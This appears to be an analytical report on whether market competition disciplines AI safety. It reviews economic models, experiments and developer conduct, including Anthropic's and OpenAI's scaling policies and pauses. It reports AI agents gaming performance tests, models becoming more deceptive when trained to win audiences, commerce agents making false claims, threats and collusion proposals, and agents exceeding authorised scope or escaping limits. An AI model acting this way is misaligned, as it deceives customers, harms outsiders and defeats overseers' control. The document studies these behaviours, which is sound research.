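A firm that has chosen its AI agent carefully may still be unable to control how the agent uses its computing capacity. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models agents that split this capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the underlying problem. The agent's objective combines the firm's profit with the score from the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but cannot enforce a particular split.

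Prices discourage some of this diversion. When agents everywhere do less useful work, firms need fewer employees at the existing wage, so wages fall. An extra unit of useful AI work becomes more profitable because such work is scarcer and the labour that complements it is cheaper. In Pinter's main example, if agents diverted half of all capacity, the value of another useful unit would rise by 74%, compared with 59% if wages stayed the same. This gives the agents more reason to return to useful work, although employees bear part of the cost through lower pay.

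Diversion also makes a common loss more likely, for example because trouble at one firm spreads through shared systems. The risk of such a loss weakens the effect of prices, because the loss destroys profits but not the agent's test score. Each agent ignores its own contribution to the total risk because that contribution is so small. In the same example, a common loss destroys 99% of output, and diverting half of all capacity makes one 92% likely. With that risk included, the expected value of another useful unit falls by 84% instead of rising.

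The economy can therefore settle at very different levels of diversion:

| Share of capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Average output left, compared with no diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 17% |
| 87% | 99% | Under 2% |

The three rows have the same firms, technology and agents' objectives, and differ only in what the agents expect. If the agents expect little diversion, future profits look secure and useful work is attractive. If they expect a great deal of diversion, those profits look nearly worthless and pursuing the test score is more attractive. The middle outcome is unstable because a small change in expectations grows and moves the economy away from it.

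Small changes in the agents' objectives can also have large effects. In this example, the weight on the test score is 0.023. The agents divert nothing if the weight is below about 0.017, and only the worst outcome remains if it is above about 0.027. Between those values, the economy could settle at either extreme, so a market that appears well behaved could deteriorate suddenly.

Nobody has measured these weights. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence because the models had no measurements either, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory. The feedback would also disappear if a common loss reduced the agents' test scores in the same proportion as profits.

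Firms can pay to check their agents, but checking alone may achieve less than they expect. If every firm checks more, agents do more useful work, wages rise, and useful work becomes less profitable, which restores some of the incentive to divert. Pinter finds that moving a little of every firm's spending from additional AI capacity to checking can help more. No single firm has enough reason to do this, because most of the reduction in common risk benefits others.

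### Four conditions for market discipline

*Market discipline* is pressure towards safety that comes from customers, prices and the cost of failures. It works only if losses fall on buyers or sellers, buyers can see quality, customers can switch, and competing systems don't make the same errors. The ready-meal maker's choice of purchasing agent shows what happens when only one of these conditions fails.

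| What has changed | Expected cost of the $12,000 agent | Expected cost of the $18,000 agent | Buyer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; all four conditions hold | $32,000 | $26,000 | Safer agent |
| Outsiders bear the loss | $12,000 | $18,000 | Cheaper agent |
| The buyer cannot compare quality and assumes a 7% risk for both | $26,000 | $32,000 | Cheaper agent |
| The buyer already has the cheaper agent, and leaving it costs $10,000 | $32,000 | $36,000 in the first year | Cheaper agent, unless it plans to stay for two years |
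| The safer agent's extra check repeats most of the first agent's mistakes, so its risk is 9% | $32,000 | $36,000 | Cheaper agent |

Safety is hard to judge from experience, because a buyer who used the riskier agent for three years would have a 73% chance of seeing no failures. Buyers therefore need independent tests or shared records of failures, though testing one agent by itself would still miss failures that arise between agents. None of these papers measured how well real buyers judge the safety of AI systems or how readily they switch.

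Customers can also find it too easy to switch providers. Tsoy's model with several providers has to include something that keeps customers from moving freely between them. Otherwise, the providers would cut fees until they earned nothing from serving customers, and would leave the market. Customers need to be able to leave an unsafe provider, but a provider needs to keep enough of them to recover what it spends on safety.

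The first three conditions all fail for the flower wholesaler. Neither the buyers nor the sellers of the agents pay for the flowers it loses, it cannot see which agents the other firms use, and it has no order with the sellers that it could take elsewhere. A liability rule that makes the responsible firms pay can fix the first failure, and the other two then matter much less. Once the ready-meal maker has to pay for the losses that blocked roads cause, only the maker needs to be able to compare agents and switch.

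Liability addresses the fourth condition less directly. If every agent on the market has the same flaw, a firm that pays for the damage has no safer agent to buy. It can still limit what its agent may do, or pay more to the first developer that fixes the flaw.

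## What experiments and company conduct show about competition

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who rated the severity of competition between AI developers at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest of the risks listed. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments took no further measures. Measurements of how competition affects safety are scarcer than expert opinions, and some suggest that it improves safety while others suggest that it reduces it.

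### A race game with real money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to play rival companies in pairs. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing what the other would do. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Each round also paid a small sum, in units worth two pence:

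| Player's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, and players who tied got 50 each. A winner could then lose everything earned in the game, with a probability equal to the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

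Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general taste for risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. In the main analysis of 338 participants, 56% of choices were unsafe at each level. The figure was 64% at a maximum of 10%, but the researchers added that group later.

The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. If a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and both players always play safe, they tie and each earns 59 units. If one player makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the race outright. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that choice carries only a 10% risk of losing everything, so the player can expect about 99 units. A little carelessness therefore added little risk and could decide the race, and this combination is also the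 most dangerous one in the mathematical race models.

The paper's main findings come from an exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after the predictions had failed. The odds that a player chose unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe more often, but this result is much weaker than the title suggests. It applied when both players had just chosen safe, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. When a player had just chosen unsafe and the rival had chosen safe, the player tended to choose unsafe more often if ahead.

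Fernández Domingos and Han do not claim that one move caused the next, because each choice depended on everything that had happened in the race so far. Every player had a rival, so we can't tell from the experiment how the same people would have behaved alone. The risk also fell on the player who took it. Some people might be more reckless with a stranger's money and others more careful, so the results are weak evidence about developers whose failures harm outsiders.

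### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition among systems in use. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each subject, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini each chose the one they preferred and gave their reasons. One training method taught the model to write more like the winning versions. A second method also taught it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the results for deception and other harmful content.

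| Setting | Reported gain | Reported change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing up 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | Disinformation up 22.3%, populist rhetoric up 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation up 188.6%, encouragement of harmful behaviour up 16.3% |

"6.3% more sales" means that the trained model beat the untrained one in about 56.3% of contests, where 50% would be a tie. The figures for harm are relative increases, some from a very low level. Deceptive pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of all pitches, or about three more in a thousand. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds the trained and untrained models had the same rate of deception. The increase in social media disinformation, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, is much harder to dismiss.

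Two of the three rows also combine results from different training methods or models. In sales, the 6.3% gain came from the first training method, which raised deception by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise in deception came from the second. In elections, the gain in votes came from Llama and the increases in harm came from Qwen. The social media row describes one model trained in one way, but Llama, trained in the same way, produced 28.9% less disinformation. Still, harm rose in the other nine combinations of model and type of harm.

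El and Zou repeated the work with a second simulated audience, described by age, education and income instead of by life story. Deceptive sales pitches rose by 18.0% on average and populist rhetoric by 19.3%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%. The increases in deceptive pitches and populism therefore appeared with both audiences, while the results for disinformation and harmful behaviour depended on the audience. In a separate test, real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, which suggests that training did make its pitches more persuasive.

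The simulated customers could not find out whether a pitch was true. In one example, a trained model described a smartwatch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A real buyer could have returned the case and left a bad review, but in the experiment the false claim could only help. Market discipline fails when buyers cannot see quality, so the theory predicts this result. The experiment did not compare strong competition with weak, and a company with no competitors could also train a model to please its audience.

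### Changing what a market charges for

Testing whether competition rewards safety when sellers pay for failures requires an experiment that varies what sellers pay for. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) came close to running one in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They started with 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different instructions, and gave them one hard arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

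In one market, a wrong answer cost the agent 500 units, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of a profitable agent's instructions. The agents never learned the payment rules or their own results. In a comparison group without payments, the researchers replaced agents at random.

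| Rule | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Unprofitable agents went bankrupt in both markets, but accuracy rose in one and collapsed in the other. Accuracy rose to 67% without any payments, which suggests that the rewritten instructions may have helped by themselves and that perhaps half of the improvement came from the fine. The token charge did not depend on accuracy. It favoured agents that wrote less, and those agents made more mistakes. An operator that rewards its sales agent only for closing deals quickly could unintentionally make it less careful in the same way.

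This is the best experimental support for the claim so far, though the markets Pilgrim and colleagues designed differed in more than one respect. A stricter test would charge for tokens in both markets and impose fines for mistakes in only one. The experiment also had no customers who could leave and no outsiders a wrong answer could hurt.

Agents can also behave badly without training or selection. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents had instructions to make a profit, with no mention of honesty. About 12.6% of the emails contained a false claim, a threat, manipulation or a proposal to collude. The odds that an agent's next email to a competitor was of this kind were 1.65 times as high if it had recently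 received one from that competitor. People in the race game responded to each other in much the same way.

Rivalry is only part of the explanation. Most of the offending emails contained false statements, including 137 false claims about payments that the sender could have checked against its own bank records. Li and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning in 218 cases and confirmed a bad intention in only 33, so many agents may have been careless. The study had no comparison group of agents that wrote emails without competing.

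They also found no detectable link between falling revenue and misconduct. That seems to conflict with *MemeEconomy* (2026), in which all ten models tested chose harmful content more often under pressure to survive, by an average of 14.83 percentage points. The results probably differ because the pressure in *MemeEconomy* came from how the researchers framed the task, whereas the vending agents had to notice their own falling sales. Wording also mattered in *The Missing Red Line* (2026), where models went along with harmful requests more often as the operator's commercial instructions became more forceful. Only Claude Opus 4.5 avoided catastrophic failures in every scenario. A monopolist could write the same instructions, but *Evolving Deception* (2026) came closer to testing real rivalry. Its agents bid for contracts and revised their own strategies, and they drifted towards deceiving customers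 even though honest strategies could still succeed.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Developers' conduct is better evidence about developers than chatbots' behavior in simulated markets, but it has no control group. Much of this evidence concerns promises. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and noted that most such risk management is voluntary.

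The best-known promise came from Anthropic, whose *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out capability levels, the protections each required and a commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced this approach with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

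Anthropic's new position is the clearest sign of a race in developers' conduct. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The position also resembles the race models in which a leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

Competition is a convenient excuse, though, because it moves the blame to somebody else. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who had pushed for the change, says that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On that account, Anthropic did not break its promise under competitive pressure, because the promise had always depended on competitors. A critic who responded on the forum LessWrong, however, remembered Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible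 Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi considers an explanation based on competitive pressure alone too simple but not wrong.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it announces the change and keeps its protections stronger than the other developer's.

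Clauses that let a company loosen its safeguards when rivals are careless are ambiguous evidence. In a race, they let carelessness spread from one company to the next, as unsafe moves spread between players in the game. But companies that keep to a safe speed together also rely on the threat to abandon it if one of them cheats, and these clauses make that threat public. To work as cooperation, a clause would also need to tighten safeguards when rivals are careful, and rivals would need to be able to see what the company is doing.

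### Pauses, a shelved model and matching promises

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, both it and OpenAI paused some work anyway. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after another agent had escaped its limits, OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

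Also in September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

| Conduct | Best reading | What else could explain it |
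|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | A race | The old rules were hard to apply, or competition was a respectable excuse |
| Clauses tied to rivals' safeguards | A race or conditional cooperation | Lawyers wanted room to change the policy |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Market discipline, through the cost of failures | The companies feared regulation, or thought continuing was dangerous |
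| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Market discipline | The same fears, or ordinary product problems |
| Matching promises on evaluators | Neither | The companies wanted goodwill, or each was willing to act only if the other did |
| White House Accord | Neither | Political pressure, or a wish to avoid binding rules |

The case for market discipline is strongest for GPT-6.1 Astra. A business that buys an agent bears some of the loss when the agent exceeds its authority, so a model that does this is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Customers had less to do with the pauses in training, since the escaped agents mainly harmed outsiders. The pressure to pause more likely came from the burden of dealing with failures, such as OpenAI's long search through its records, and from the prospect of lawsuits, which companies could anticipate before California sued in November.

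The pauses also don't refute the idea of a race. A company can be racing and still stop when its own systems get out of control. A two-week pause does little to a company's competitive position if its lead is longer than that or its main rival has stopped too. A long pause by one company while a close rival kept going and took its customers would be stronger evidence against a race. None of the pauses in August and September clearly fits that description.

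The promises on evaluators were easy to make and are hard to interpret until someone carries them out. Altman's prompt agreement fits the situation Askell and colleagues describe, in which a developer will run a safety test if it is confident enough that the other will too, but it fits a public relations contest equally well. The Accord puts six companies under the same terms, so none falls behind another signatory by accepting an audit. Whether an audit changes anything depends on who chooses the auditor, and other industries have experience with that.

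### Emissions tests, hospitals and banks

In New York State, private garages test vehicle emissions, and drivers choose which garage to use. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, while a dirty car that passes harms everyone who breathes the air. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. The state restricted the price of a test, so garages had few ways to attract customers besides leniency. The pattern is hard to explain by cleaner cars alone, though pass rates do not prove that any particular inspector cheated.

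This is the closest parallel to the flower wholesaler's position. The customers could judge quality and easily go elsewhere, but the quality they wanted harmed others. The Accord could have a similar problem if it lets developers choose and replace their own auditors, because an auditor that fails a model would risk losing the client. Assigning auditors at random, or having a public body pay them, would remove much of the pressure to pass models.

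A study of hospitals in England found the opposite. From 2006, patients could choose where to have planned treatment, and the government paid hospitals a fixed price for each case. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) compared hospitals that had many potential rivals with hospitals that had few, before and after the reform. Death rates fell further at hospitals with many potential rivals, and costs there did not rise. A 10% fall in market concentration was associated with a fall of about 2.9% in the death rate after heart attacks.

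Heart attack patients rarely choose their hospital. Pollock and colleagues (2011), in *No evidence that patient choice in the NHS saves lives*, therefore objected to a similar study, arguing that choice could hardly have saved people who arrived by ambulance. Supporters of the research reply that heart attack deaths are a sign of how well a whole hospital is run. If they are right, competition for patients who could choose also helped patients who could not, which would be encouraging for bystanders to AI systems. But in a hospital the same doctors and managers serve both groups, whereas an AI purchasing agent could serve its customer well by never overspending and still harm bystanders by blocking a road.

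The fixed price probably mattered a good deal. In the 1990s, English hospitals competed under a system in which buyers of care negotiated prices and had little information on clinical quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that hospitals facing more competition cut waiting times, which buyers could see, but their death rates after heart attacks rose. AI developers and sellers of agents also compete on price, and their customers can see speed much more easily than safety, so their market is closer to the hospital market of the 1990s than to the one after 2006. Published safety tests would bring it closer to the later system, but only for the risks that the tests measure.

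Evidence from banking is more relevant to developers whose failures could cause losses greater than their assets. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that American banks took more risk after new competition reduced the value of their protected markets. A bank that expects smaller future profits has less to lose by failing. Deposit insurance added to the incentive to take risks, because insured depositors had little reason to move their money out of a risky bank.

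Competition can make banks riskier even without deposit insurance. In *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) studied American national banks in the nineteenth century, before federal deposit insurance existed. The capital needed to open a bank jumped once a town's population passed a certain size, so otherwise similar towns had different barriers to entry. Where entry was easier, banks lent more and the local economy benefited, but the banks also took more risks and were more likely to fail.

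Economists still disagree about whether competition makes banks take more risks. Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, pointed out that a bank with few rivals can charge higher interest, which may push its borrowers into riskier projects. That argument is specific to lending and has no obvious counterpart in AI. Keeley's argument does apply to AI, since a developer with thin margins has less to lose in a disaster and less money to pay the victims. But modern banks must hold capital against losses and let supervisors inspect their books, while an AI developer can usually release a model without showing that it could pay for any damage the model causes.
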